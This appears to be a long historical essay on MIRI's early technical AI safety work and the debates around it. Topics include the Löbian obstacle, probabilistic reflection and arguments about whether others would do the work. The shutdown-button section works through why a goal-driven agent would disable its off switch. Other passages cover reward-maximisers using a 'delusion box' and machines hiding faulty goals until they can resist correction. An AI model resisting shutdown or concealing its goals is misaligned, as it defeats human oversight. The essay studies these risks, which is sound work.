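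$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } T \vdash \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

The agent's goal is now to keep the reactor cool for the next $\kappa$ steps. Its successor will act only on a proof that the reactor stays cool for $\kappa$ steps after the handover. The rule lets the agent conclude that the reactor will stay cool for $\kappa - 1$ of those steps. The agent can check the step before the handover itself, which brings the total to $\kappa$, so it approves the successor. Löb's theorem does not block this reasoning, because the agent never claims that what its theory proves is true, only that a slightly weaker statement is true.

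The theory is true whatever number $\kappa$ stands for, because it holds trivially for 0 and, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Outside observers can therefore see that the reactor will stay cool for any number of steps, and so forever. The agent knows only that things will go well for some finite number of steps, and it doesn't know how many. The method also doesn't work for goals that can't be divided neatly into steps, such as "press the button some day".

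Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded such devices as partial answers. Their draft left open how an agent should approve successors when it reasons with probabilities, as any real-world agent would have to.

### Probabilities in place of truth

Christiano's idea from the November 2012 workshop started from a related limit that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. A language that can refer to its own sentences cannot contain a word "true" that applies to exactly the true ones. If it did, one could write the sentence $L$, "$L$ is not true", which would be true exactly when it is not true. An agent needs such a word to say "whatever my successor proves is true", so it faces both Tarski's limit and Löb's theorem.

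Christiano proposed that the agent assign every sentence a probability $P$, and that its language be able to talk about $P$. The obvious requirement, that the agent know its own probabilities exactly, also fails. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example $G$, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If you give $G$ 20% and know that you do, you know that $G$ is true and should give it 100%. If you give it 30% or more and know that you do, you know that $G$ is false and should give it 0%.

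The paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, therefore asks for slightly less. Its reflection principle is

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}\big) = 1,$$

for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$. If the probability of $\varphi$ lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. But the agent never has to know the probability exactly. It can now give $G$ a probability of exactly 30 percent. Asked whether its probability for $G$ lies between 29.99 and 30.01 percent, it says yes with complete confidence. Asked whether it is below 30, it says that there is a 30 percent chance of that, which is the right answer, since that is what $G$ says.

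The remaining step is to show that one assignment can do this for all sentences at once. For each possible assignment $P$, consider the set of all coherent assignments that would describe $P$ correctly, up to these small margins. The proof needs a $P$ that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result that economists use to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that such a $P$ exists but gives no method for finding it.

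MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A reader of Yudkowsky's post noticed that the draft's main theorem, as stated, was trivial, because a $P$ that took only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof did establish the stronger result the authors had meant, and they corrected the statement. Another reader was uneasy that the principle runs in only one direction. One author said he would have liked exact statements but could live without them, since he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either.

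A reader raised a more serious worry about decisions, imagining an agent that must choose between $A$, which pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true, and $B$, which always pays 5. The sentence is self-referential, like $G$, and the agent gives it a probability of 10 percent, so $A$ should be worth 9. But the reflection principle allows the agent to believe that if it chose $A$, the sentence would probably be true. It then chooses $B$, and because it never chooses $A$, nothing corrects the belief. The margins of error that removed the paradox also made this problem possible. Someone else in the thread had tried to use the theory in the same way and had run into similar trouble.

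Yudkowsky said the Löbian obstacle remained. Calling it solved would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. He was more interested in how the result had come about. The four participants had spent the week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea would not work, and they got something promising a day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky thought that people without a self-modifying agent in mind would have stopped at the impossibility proofs and published those. This is a good argument for giving mathematicians a purpose, though it rests on a single week's work.

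### Why work on a problem that might not matter?

In October 2013, Steinhardt was trying to understand Yudkowsky's research strategy. He suggested that one sensible way to attack a very large problem is to find a difficulty that any solution must overcome, and he offered the Löbian obstacle as an example. Yudkowsky told him that it was not such a difficulty. Steinhardt said that in that case he didn't know why Yudkowsky cared about it.

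Yudkowsky answered that the obstacle was "a problem crisp enough that other people can work on". He acknowledged that a successful theory of AI might avoid it by taking another route, or that somebody might find a very simple solution. But it was a precise example of something nobody knew how to do, and he found it extremely hard to isolate anything in this area that others could work on. He cared about reflectivity, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself, and the obstacle was a place to start studying it.

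Steinhardt was surprised, because he had heard Yudkowsky call the obstacle "not a big obstacle" several times and had always taken this to mean it was small. (He added a note to the transcript explaining that his remarks about the obstacle were attempts to understand Yudkowsky, not his own view.) Yudkowsky was puzzled in turn, because he thought he had said this repeatedly and that MIRI's disclaimers about logic should have made it plain. Steinhardt had taken those disclaimers to mean that the field needed something better than logic, and that work on the obstacle was the first step towards it.

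Steinhardt then asked for an example of a possible way around the obstacle. Yudkowsky named Christiano's theory, which he called "extremely representative" of what a solution could look like, although he didn't know whether it was the right one. On Christiano's reading, Tarski's limit comes from demanding infinite precision and disappears once a tiny margin of error is allowed. If the Löbian obstacle is similar, it is a feature of the exact formal systems logicians use, and an AI that reasons with probabilities might never encounter it. Steinhardt suggested that MIRI include the example in its write-up. Yudkowsky had already done so in the tiling agents paper, which Steinhardt had only skimmed.

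I think Steinhardt's reading was understandable. When an institute worried about human extinction publishes a 20,000-word paper on an "obstacle", readers will naturally assume that the institute thinks the obstacle is in the way.

Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He would find it sad, but still plausible, if the work on it had taught MIRI nothing about how reflectivity works. He thought it much less likely, though possible, that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. He would be astonished to hear that the intelligence explosion was not the thing to worry about. MIRI's programme could therefore continue even if the obstacle proved irrelevant, but it would be harder to justify if working on the obstacle had taught MIRI nothing about self-reference.

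### Extracting a toy problem: the shutdown button

Near the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt tried to devise a new toy problem on the spot, using the agent that keeps its own off switch. Steinhardt's two failed attempts to define the problem precisely show what Yudkowsky thought a simplification could leave out and what it had to keep.

He was willing to simplify nearly everything about the world. The agent could be alone, in a tidy environment that it understood completely, with a light in the sky that sometimes came on as the signal to shut down. Its goal could be to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks. But he insisted on keeping the conflict between this goal and shutting down. An agent that shuts down builds a shorter stack, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to remove its shutdown switch. He granted that copying the switch's code from one version of the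 agent to the next is a solved problem, since programs that reproduce their own code have long existed, but he wanted an agent that had no reason to leave the code out.

Some made-up numbers show why this is hard. Suppose the agent will build a stack of ten blocks if left alone and four if somebody presses the button partway through, and that it puts the chance of a press at one half. If it leaves the button alone, it expects seven blocks. If it disables the button, it gets ten, so it disables the button. Steinhardt's suggestions prompted Yudkowsky to mention one possible remedy, which is to put a term for the button into the agent's goals. Say the agent counts a shutdown as worth $c$ extra blocks. Then:

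| Bonus for shutdown | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 2$ | 6 | 10 | To disable the button |
| $c = 6$ | 10 | 10 | Nothing either way |
| $c = 8$ | 12 | 10 | To get the button pressed |

Only a bonus of exactly six leaves people free to decide. Even then, the agent has no reason to look after the button, and might drop it in the next rewrite to save space. Yudkowsky also had in mind a harder version of the problem, in which the agent protects the button from stray laser beams but not from its programmers. An indifferent agent would not protect it from the laser beams.

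The two men disagreed about what to do next. Steinhardt thought that computer scientists who prove that programs have the intended properties had probably come close to solving the easy version. The hard version depended on other problems, including AIXI's inability to locate itself in the world. In Steinhardt's models, the signal came from outside, where the agent could not affect it. Yudkowsky called this a "Cartesian" boundary, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. Steinhardt did not see how to remove it without first solving the more basic problem.

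Yudkowsky wanted to confront the conflict in a simple world first and add the complications later. Steinhardt's objection sounded to him like a claim that the problem was not yet crisp enough. Steinhardt denied this. He thought one could state the problem exactly, but that the statement would contain exact statements of several other problems, which should come first.

Steinhardt said he would first solve the very easy version to make sure he understood it, then look at everything that went wrong with the hard version and choose one important difficulty that did not depend on too much else. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and said he had arrived at the shutdown button in much the same way, by starting from "build a Friendly AI" and working down. By the end they agreed on the method, though it had led them to different problems.

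### Studying machines that nobody can build

Muehlhauser and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a more general case for early work in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2014 article for *Communications of the ACM*. They argued that researchers can learn useful things about advanced AI from idealised models long before anyone can build it. They took the term "exploratory engineering" from K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, who used it for working out what the laws of nature would allow people to build with tools they do not yet have.

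Rocketry is the kind of case that makes this attractive. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed a rocket gains, $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its mass with and without fuel. Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 4, the rocket has to weigh about seven times as much full as empty, ignoring gravity and air resistance on the way up. Tsiolkovsky could see from this that spaceflight was possible, that it would need energetic fuels, and that it would help to drop empty tanks along the way. The first satellite went up 54 years later.

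AIXI has a similar role in AI, since nobody can build it but people can prove things about it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau did so in 2011 by giving several idealised agents a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own observations. An agent that maximises reward, as AIXI does, will use the box, so people could study this weakness in its goal without building a dangerous machine.

The comparison with rockets is limited, however. Tsiolkovsky's equation follows from the conservation of momentum, which every rocket obeys, but no such law guarantees that a real AI will resemble AIXI or search for proofs in a formal theory. Steinhardt raised this objection about the shutdown problem, where he thought Yudkowsky's term "rational agent" presupposed too much about what an AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that these were very mainstream assumptions and that he would accept any other general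 framework, as long as the agent in it planned ahead and still left the button alone. That is a fair offer, but any result would still depend on the chosen framework's assumptions. A theorem about idealised agents can show that a danger is possible and give designers something to check for, but it can't show that a particular machine has the problem.

### The risk of choosing problems that are easy to state

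Choosing problems for their crispness is risky because crispness may have little to do with importance. A problem can be easy to state because somebody has simplified away whatever made it matter. Crisp problems are also especially easy to produce in logic, so a search for them will tend to find logical ones, whether or not future AI has much to do with logic.

The October meeting gives some reason to worry. When Steinhardt said he preferred the question of how an AI could learn its goals, Yudkowsky replied that he had nothing else as good as the Löbian obstacle. He could state other things that nobody knew how to do, but they were "not as crisp". Earlier he had insisted on deciding which problems are important by working backwards from what a finished Friendly AI needs. He did get to reflectivity that way, because he expected only about a tenth of the work to go into the rule that gives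 the AI its goals, and the rest into building an AI in which that rule survives self-improvement. But he chose the Löbian obstacle because he could state it crisply, rather than by working backwards.

This work took a lot of time by MIRI's standards. In its review of 2013, MIRI estimated that the tiling agents paper took about two months of researcher time, and three of that year's five workshops focused on self-reflective agents and the related question of how to reason when you can't work out all the consequences of what you know. After the paper, MIRI tried a less time-consuming method for another problem. Yudkowsky put his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into readable posts.

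Muehlhauser liked that many of MIRI's problems can be stated without mentioning Friendly AI, or sometimes AI at all, because a logician who cared nothing for MIRI's worries could still find them interesting. But he also warned that people who aren't thinking about Friendly AI can work all day on something very close to what MIRI cares about and produce nothing of value to it. The people who had contributed most had the larger problem in mind. This somewhat weakens the case for crispness, because if outsiders need the background to do useful work, an exact statement is not enough to hand the problem over to them.

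A rough test of a toy problem is to put some of the complications back and see whether the difficulty remains. The shutdown button does better on this test than the Löbian obstacle, although Yudkowsky found it less crisp. An agent that wants a tall stack of blocks has a reason to keep itself running whether it reasons with proofs or probabilities, and whether its world is simple or messy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically.

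But Armstrong had shown that the obstacle was gone, not that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. In 2025, Demski and colleagues were still sketching basic results on when such agents would. This fits fairly well with Yudkowsky telling Steinhardt that the obstacle might not matter, but that somebody would still have to work out how an agent can trust its successor.

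## The argument that no one else would do the work in time

Even if a safe AI needed new mathematics, AI developers might have paid for the work. They had far more money and staff than MIRI, and presumably did not want their own machines to get out of hand. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky answered this at the start, saying that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, that he didn't particularly expect this to change, and that MIRI should therefore just go and do it.

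MIRI argued that people doing ordinary work on making AI more capable would not learn how to give a machine the right goals or how to keep those goals stable while it rewrites itself, or at least not before somebody built a machine that needed the answers. This claim is narrower than "AI companies don't care about safety", since a company could take great care that its self-driving cars never hit anyone without working on either problem.

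MIRI's staff gave several reasons for thinking that no one else would do the work in time. They argued that the market would reward performance, and that commercial systems could do without the hard part of goal specification. They also pointed out that almost nobody was doing the work in 2013. The mathematics, they said, might take decades, and people might start to worry only when AI was fairly close.

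### How far commercial incentives would reach

Steinhardt thought developers would need part of the solution, a "meta-utility function", for their own purposes. This is a rule by which an AI works out what its goals should be, so that nobody has to write them in directly. He argued that as people asked AI systems for more complicated things, they would find it harder to spell out what they wanted and would look for indirect ways to convey it. He thought developers would have plenty of incentive to get this right before anyone built a superhuman machine.

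"Great! Who's working on it?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt did not know of anyone. Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

Steinhardt then pointed to some research that went part of the way. A program watches an expert drive a car and infers what goals would make somebody drive like that. Suppose a driver can get home by 3 kilometres of smooth road or 2 kilometres of bumpy track, and she takes the road. If a kilometre of each surface costs her $w_{\text{smooth}}$ or $w_{\text{bumpy}}$, her choice shows that

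$$3\,w_{\text{smooth}} < 2\,w_{\text{bumpy}},$$

so she minds a bumpy kilometre more than one and a half times as much as a smooth one. More trips narrow the weights further, and the program can then choose routes she would like without anyone having written down her preferences.

Yudkowsky asked whether the driving program came with the types of road already sorted, and it did. He said he would have been very impressed if it had formed the concept of slipperiness by itself. Steinhardt said only that people were working on the general problem, not that the driving program came close to solving it. He added that most programs for learning facts were about as simple-minded, since they too choose from a fixed family of possible beliefs.

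Yudkowsky accepted that commercial incentives would take developers part of the way. He could well believe they would produce software that notices a user changing "Fred" to "George" in several variable names and offers to change the rest. But he doubted that there was a gradual commercial path all the way to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AI should act on extrapolated human values. If he had seen such a path, he said, he would have set the problem aside and expected industry to solve it. Steinhardt granted that there might be no such path to CEV, but thought there was one to meta-utility functions.

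Yudkowsky expected the path to end because commercial systems would stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. He illustrated what they would lack with *Super Mario Bros.*, in which a player jumps on one creature, dodges another and eats a mushroom. To tell what the player wanted, an AI that had never heard of video games would have to form the concept of survival and then notice that all these moves serve it. Steinhardt answered that an AI unable to form new concepts would have problems anyway, so developers would have to give it that ability.

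Yudkowsky's better example came from psychology. People feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so many would turn down a coin flip that wins them $110 or costs them $100. Someone building a Friendly AI would want to know what such a person would choose without this quirk. An AI that only has to predict or influence people doesn't need to know, because the quirk is part of how they behave, and the same seems true of a company selling to them. Steinhardt thought that a good enough model of a person would contain her actual desires anyway, as perhaps one of a thousand concepts, though the AI might not treat that one as special. If so, commercial work would solve much of the problem, but somebody would still have to connect the right concept to the AI's actions.

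In a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to badly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. On this view, AI safety is an extension of avoiding serious software errors, which engineers already have reasons to do. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar under the name "trustworthy autonomous programs", but said that some people were not excited about that framing.

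Christiano made the strongest case for incentives. *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions Muehlhauser posted in June 2013, quotes his argument that as long as control of AI remains unsatisfactory, developers have about as much to gain from improving control as from improving capability. A powerful system that won't do what its owner wants is a poor product. Christiano also expected each control problem to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, which would give people practice.

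Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argued the opposite, that economic incentives favour speed over safety. They added that governments might race each other to build such a powerful tool, and that scientists get carried away. They quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as saying that people go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards.

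The incentives Christiano describes apply only to faults that owners can see. If a machine behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, its faulty goals cost the company nothing in the meantime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for them. The argument therefore depends more on whether such faults would stay hidden than on whether companies care about control in general.

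### Performance first, understanding second

Yudkowsky also argued from the history of AI. He said that researchers had put their effort first into finding algorithms that worked and only then into understanding them, and that when an algorithm was hard to understand, they gave up trying and used it anyway.

Steinhardt disagreed at first. In his experience, getting a program to work and understanding it were interleaved, because nobody can get a program working without debugging it, and debugging requires some idea of what is going on inside. Yudkowsky replied that the pressure to understand was still secondary, and led to just enough understanding to fix bugs or put a neat graph in a journal. Steinhardt then agreed that this was the problem.

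They agreed less about which way the field was moving. Yudkowsky said that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of connections, had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were the most popular approach at the time. Yudkowsky answered that the mystery of how networks worked was less of an attraction with the newer kinds, and that researchers now liked theory and systems whose inner workings they could understand. This answer helped his critics more than him, because it suggested that the field was improving without MIRI.

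Amodei asked whether researchers, who already cared more about transparency than they had 20 or 30 years before, had two times, ten times or a hundred times further to go. Yudkowsky compared the gap to the one between existing charities and charities designed primarily to be transparent to GiveWell and only secondarily to be effective. Amodei pointed out that some charities managed this. Yudkowsky took the comparison to show that the gap was huge, and added that working on transparency would not produce Friendly AI unless transparency turned out to be easy.

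Yudkowsky's most concrete evidence was about loans. Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI, had once asked him to help with a handbook chapter on machine ethics. Yudkowsky had trouble finding a present-day problem interesting enough to include, so he invented one in which a bank forbids its system to look at an applicant's race, but the system learns from something correlated with race and turns down black applicants anyway. He said this then "basically, actually happened", because the system's builders had not made it a priority that people could see how it decided.

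The example is weaker than it sounds, because Yudkowsky named no bank and was unsure of the details, though he thought the system might have used applicants' birthplaces. Amodei said that such a case would not surprise him. The example fits the claim that developers neglect even crude problems until something goes wrong. But critics who expected people to learn from failures could also use it, because somebody evidently discovered the problem, and a lender that has been caught has good reason to fix its system.

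The two readings differ on how failures would arrive. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. He expected a self-improving AI's failures to be different in kind from any that came before. Christiano's sequence of gradually harder control problems is very close to the pattern Yudkowsky did not expect.

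### Neglect as an observation

Yudkowsky was most confident in his simplest claim, that almost nobody was working on Friendly AI. At the end of 2013, Muehlhauser and Bostrom named only two institutes as working most directly on the dangers of AI. They ran those institutes, so they were not impartial, but none of the critics at the October meeting disputed that the field was nearly empty.

Karnofsky asked why academics would not do the work. He thought they mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it matters most, and that good academics would do good work on Friendly AI if something else drew them to it. Yudkowsky thought they also lacked several other things, including the habit, standard in computer security, of attacking one's own ideas. He said people invented theories of Friendly AI and never asked how those theories would fail.

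The critics' simpler explanation was that these people had not thought about the subject for long. Muehlhauser partly agreed, saying that people made things up because they did not take the problem seriously. Karnofsky added that in many new fields, outsiders say silly things until the subject gains a little credibility, and then people get much smarter about it.

Yudkowsky called this a denial of the outside view, the practice of predicting a case from the past record instead of from a story about why it will be different. "This is what I see," he said. "I assume it will continue to be that way." He did not claim to know why people neglected the problem, and he distrusted explanations because people who keep inventing justifications for a policy find it harder to change their minds. Amodei objected that when an observation has no plausible mechanism behind it, observers should wonder whether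 they are seeing it correctly.

The difficulty with Yudkowsky's extrapolation is that his critics' theory predicted the same observation. Let $N$ be the neglect of 2013, $F$ the hypothesis that the neglect lasts, and $L$ the hypothesis that people take the problem up later. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F\mid N)}{P(L\mid N)}=\frac{P(N\mid F)}{P(N\mid L)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(L)}.$$

If people respond only when a danger looks near, they will neglect it while it looks far away, so $P(N\mid L)$ is close to 1, as is $P(N\mid F)$. Observing neglect therefore barely changes the odds. Decades of neglect while AI was visibly getting closer would have been much better evidence, but nobody could have had that in 2013.

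### A late surge of concern

Amodei had suggested that once people agreed that AI was imminent, everyone would take safety seriously. Karnofsky thought this might be true but did not want to rely on it, since MIRI could do a lot of good in the meantime by raising the subject's standing among the right academics.

Yudkowsky and Amodei argued about how easily one can rally powerful people behind a safety problem. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, who had struggled to get anyone to take nuclear chain reactions seriously until a letter from Einstein reached President Roosevelt. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky didn't think a president would do so now. Amodei said that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got $100 million, though Amodei admitted that more than one letter was involved. He also said that NASA took asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the American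 military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

Yudkowsky answered by ranking problems from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI. He put the limit of what governments could grasp somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. The ranking accounts for Amodei's examples, but Yudkowsky had no case of a government failing to grasp AI once the danger was near.

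Muehlhauser had been collecting evidence on the same question. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), he set out an argument for hope whose structure came from Shulman. AI will probably give visible signs of its approach, since performance in fields like vision and speech mostly improves smoothly. Elites (leading decision-makers) tend to act on visible signs, as they did with asteroids, so they will probably take safety measures, and those measures will be enough.

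Muehlhauser was not very comforted. He thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their response to AI would probably be inadequate. Many of the notes he later added from audiobooks concern nuclear weapons, and one complicates the Roosevelt story. When scientists asked the committee set up after the letter to fund experiments, the Army's representative launched into a tirade.

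The cryptographer Wei Dai, whom Muehlhauser quoted in *Elites and AI*, suggested that mainstream elites might begin a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and find ways to control it, probably too late to make a difference. Dai raised this only as a possibility, but Christiano included a similar awakening in his main scenario. He pictured researchers moving into more relevant work and governments growing concerned, perhaps years before human-level AI.

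### Why starting late might be too late

In a footnote to a June 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser worried that elites would not find the problem fashionable until AI was "only a few decades away". By then, he thought, developing the mathematics in time would be especially difficult, and humanity would have to gamble its survival on machines it had little reason to trust.

A few decades is a long time in most research, so Muehlhauser's worry makes sense only if the mathematics takes a very long time and extra people can't speed it up much. He gave no estimate in the footnote, but Yudkowsky argued for the underlying idea that month in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. He thought Friendly AI depended on a long series of insights, each building on the last, whereas developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces. Extra researchers could work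 on those pieces at the same time, but they would speed up Friendly AI less because they couldn't work on one insight until somebody had reached the one before it.

If a project needs $W$ person-years of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes $S$ years, then $n$ researchers need at least $\max(S, W/n)$ years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mathematics of Friendly AI takes 200 person-years:

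| Researchers | Least time if the longest chain takes 25 years | Least time if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 20 | 25 years | 10 years |
| 200 | 25 years | 10 years |

Suppose elites start taking AI risk seriously 20 years before AI arrives. If the longest chain of sequential research takes 10 years, they can hire enough people to finish in time, and a small institute's earlier work matters little. If it takes 25 years, they can't finish in time however many people they hire. In that case, a few people who started a decade earlier might have made it possible to finish, because they could have left only 15 years of the chain to go.

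Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth would be good news, because it would delay unfriendly AI and leave more time for the insights Friendly AI needed. He would rather have had time run out in 2055 than in 2035.

Commenters disputed the premise. One thought that stable self-improvement was the more technical half of the problem, and that humanity had plenty of technical talent to recruit for it later. Philosophical talent, which choosing the right goals seemed to need, was scarcer. If that is right, MIRI had reason to start early on choosing goals, the half it was putting off. Another argued that institutions like peer review already let many people share work that looks serial, and that mathematicians had explored new areas quite quickly as a result.

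A third commenter counted the separate claims that the argument about growth relied on and put the probability that all of them were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost anything look improbable this way, even the moon landing, by including unnecessary steps and leaving out other routes to the same result. Another defender of the argument put the odds that Friendly AI contains insight-heavy problems of this sort between two to one and four to one. Those odds are reasonable for a guess, but nobody in the discussion had measured how long the chain was.

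The premise remained an assertion for years. In 2020, someone asked where to find the case for it in a forum post titled *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* The poster had seen Yudkowsky make the claim several times but had not found an article on it. Replies pointed to Yudkowsky's 2013 post about growth and to a podcast in which Christiano appeared to reject the idea.

Karnofsky had a different reason to wait. He hoped that better AI would help with the hardest problems. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI published after all the participants had approved it, Yudkowsky answered that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, which might leave no time to use the tools once they were good. He also doubted that anyone could make an AI both that helpful and safe. His answer applies even if the mathematics isn't serial, as long as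 the interval between useful AI and dangerous AI is short.

### Where Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky differed

Muehlhauser gave the argument less weight than Yudkowsky did. He told the October meeting that he favored technical research "significantly" because MIRI needed to start it when no one else would, but "largely" for other reasons. He expected that trying to design a Friendly AI would reveal facts about strategy that MIRI couldn't learn any other way. One was how many of the designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than an AI that converted everything into paperclips. He also hoped that technical work would attract exceptionally able people and academics, and other groups had by then taken over much of MIRI's earlier work.

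They also made different forecasts. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be working on the goal problem in 30 years. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that he expected elites to take AI safety seriously eventually, but too late. If AI companies set up serious safety teams, as some later did, that would count against Yudkowsky's forecast but not Muehlhauser's. It would also weaken Yudkowsky's case for the research more, since he had told the meeting that MIRI should do the work because civilisation wasn't doing it, while Muehlhauser had other reasons.

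### What would have counted against the claim in 2013

Yudkowsky said he would conclude that his basic observation was wrong if it came out that the National Security Agency had been running a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's. This is an honest answer, but it tests only whether people were neglecting the problem at the time, and a secret project is about the hardest kind for an outsider to find.

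Other evidence would have been easier to look for. A commercial program that watched people and formed concepts like slipperiness or survival on its own would have suggested that the market could get developers further than Yudkowsky thought. So would companies rejecting a better-performing system because they could not understand it. A series of small AI accidents, each followed by real precautions, would have supported Christiano's view that people would get practice on easier problems.

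MIRI could use its workshops to test the timing argument. If newcomers there had solved problems as fast as MIRI could state them, the shortage would have been of people and clear questions, and money could have fixed both later. Muehlhauser also asked readers for historical cases that resembled AI risk, and suggested several, including recombinant DNA and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If governments had usually acted well on early warnings in such cases, his doubts about elites would have looked weaker.

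Karnofsky believed that the weaknesses Yudkowsky saw in other people's thinking about Friendly AI would disappear once good academics took an interest. Yudkowsky expected them to persist, and Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody could check either view at the time.

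## Why mathematics rather than strategy or philosophy, and how outside researchers responded

Even if nobody else was going to do the work in time, MIRI still had to choose which neglected work to fund, because hardly anyone was doing strategic research on AI or the philosophy of Friendly AI either. The reasons it gave in April 2013 for putting mathematics first were more about what a small charity could get for its money than about AI.

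### What MIRI could buy

Muehlhauser thought that more good strategic research would be very valuable, but MIRI said it was "difficult to purchase". Very few people had the knowledge and judgement to contribute, and newcomers could not catch up by reading, because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. MIRI said that good philosophical work on Friendly AI was also hard to buy.

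MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research. In economics, people have a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less of their other work to do it than anyone else would. Suppose that in a year MIRI could write either four papers on the mathematics of Friendly AI or eight on strategy, and FHI, at Oxford, could write either one or six. MIRI is better at both, but it gives up two strategy papers for each mathematical paper, while FHI gives up six, so MIRI should do the mathematics and leave the strategy to FHI.

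These numbers are invented, and MIRI gave none. Its evidence was that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory and that MIRI's workshops had made it a hub for the subject. Standing out is easy in a nearly empty field, and this evidence doesn't show how much strategic work MIRI was giving up.

The third reason was academic "traction". Strategic papers on AI risk cross several disciplines, require speculation, and rest on assumptions that other researchers may reject, such as that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. If a paper needs four such assumptions and a typical reader has an independent 60 percent chance of accepting each one, only about 13 percent of readers will accept all four. A mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem for fun, without engaging with the strategic arguments or their assumptions.

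Mathematics was also cheap to try. The planned $5,000 workshops came to roughly $600 to $1,250 per person, a figure that almost certainly left out salaries. At that cost, MIRI could afford to vary the format and the guests and see what produced results.

### Wei Dai's case for strategy first

At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser added that technical work would attract very able people and teach MIRI about strategy. He had already defended the point about strategy against Wei Dai on Less Wrong that summer.

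Dai thought that MIRI had its priorities wrong and might be doing harm, though he was not hostile to this kind of mathematics. He had attended a workshop on decision theory in 2010, and MIRI named him first among the outside researchers behind much of the recent progress on its style of decision theory. Muehlhauser had also asked him to comment on a strategy document during the planning for 2013.

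He began with what it would take to build a Friendly AI. Every reasonable approach he had seen needed several times the resources of an ordinary AI project, or at least double. The builders would also have to rely on new philosophical ideas, and people rarely become justifiably confident in those quickly. He therefore thought a small team was very unlikely to finish before somebody built an AI without these precautions. He also thought that handing the problems to academics wouldn't help, because people who cared little about safety could use the published results before the safety work was complete. Even if MIRI's workshops produced many theorems and attracted many mathematicians, MIRI might still have no way of finishing a Friendly AI first.

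Dai also worried that people recruited to work on Friendly AI puzzles might stay for the puzzles alone, or discover that a favourite problem depended on making AI more capable and switch to that. Their interesting papers would then draw in more people. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that all this was a mistake. Another commenter doubted that the work was so dangerous, since research on self-reflection seemed more useful for keeping a machine's goals stable than for making it powerful.

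Muehlhauser replied that he had always thought Friendly AI was extremely hard, and that a non-profit had only a slim chance of building it first. He didn't think MIRI's value came from that chance. Dai accepted that he had been arguing partly against Yudkowsky's reasons, while Muehlhauser, who was answering him, had different ones.

Muehlhauser then asked whether Dai wouldn't at least prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort put into it to one with 40. Dai said this wasn't clear. An AI indifferent to people might simply destroy them, but one that narrowly missed having good values might do something much worse, such as keeping them alive to suffer. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt at Friendly AI succeeds and $m$ the amount by which it raises the chance of a near miss. Count success as $1$, an indifferent AI as $0$ and a near miss as $-k$. The attempt is then worth making only if

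$$s > k\,m.$$

With a 5 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of a near miss, Friendly AI research is a bad idea if a near miss is more than five times as bad as success is good. Muehlhauser said an earlier discussion had persuaded him that near misses could be worse than indifference. He thought technical work would do more to help people estimate the risk than any other research he could think of.

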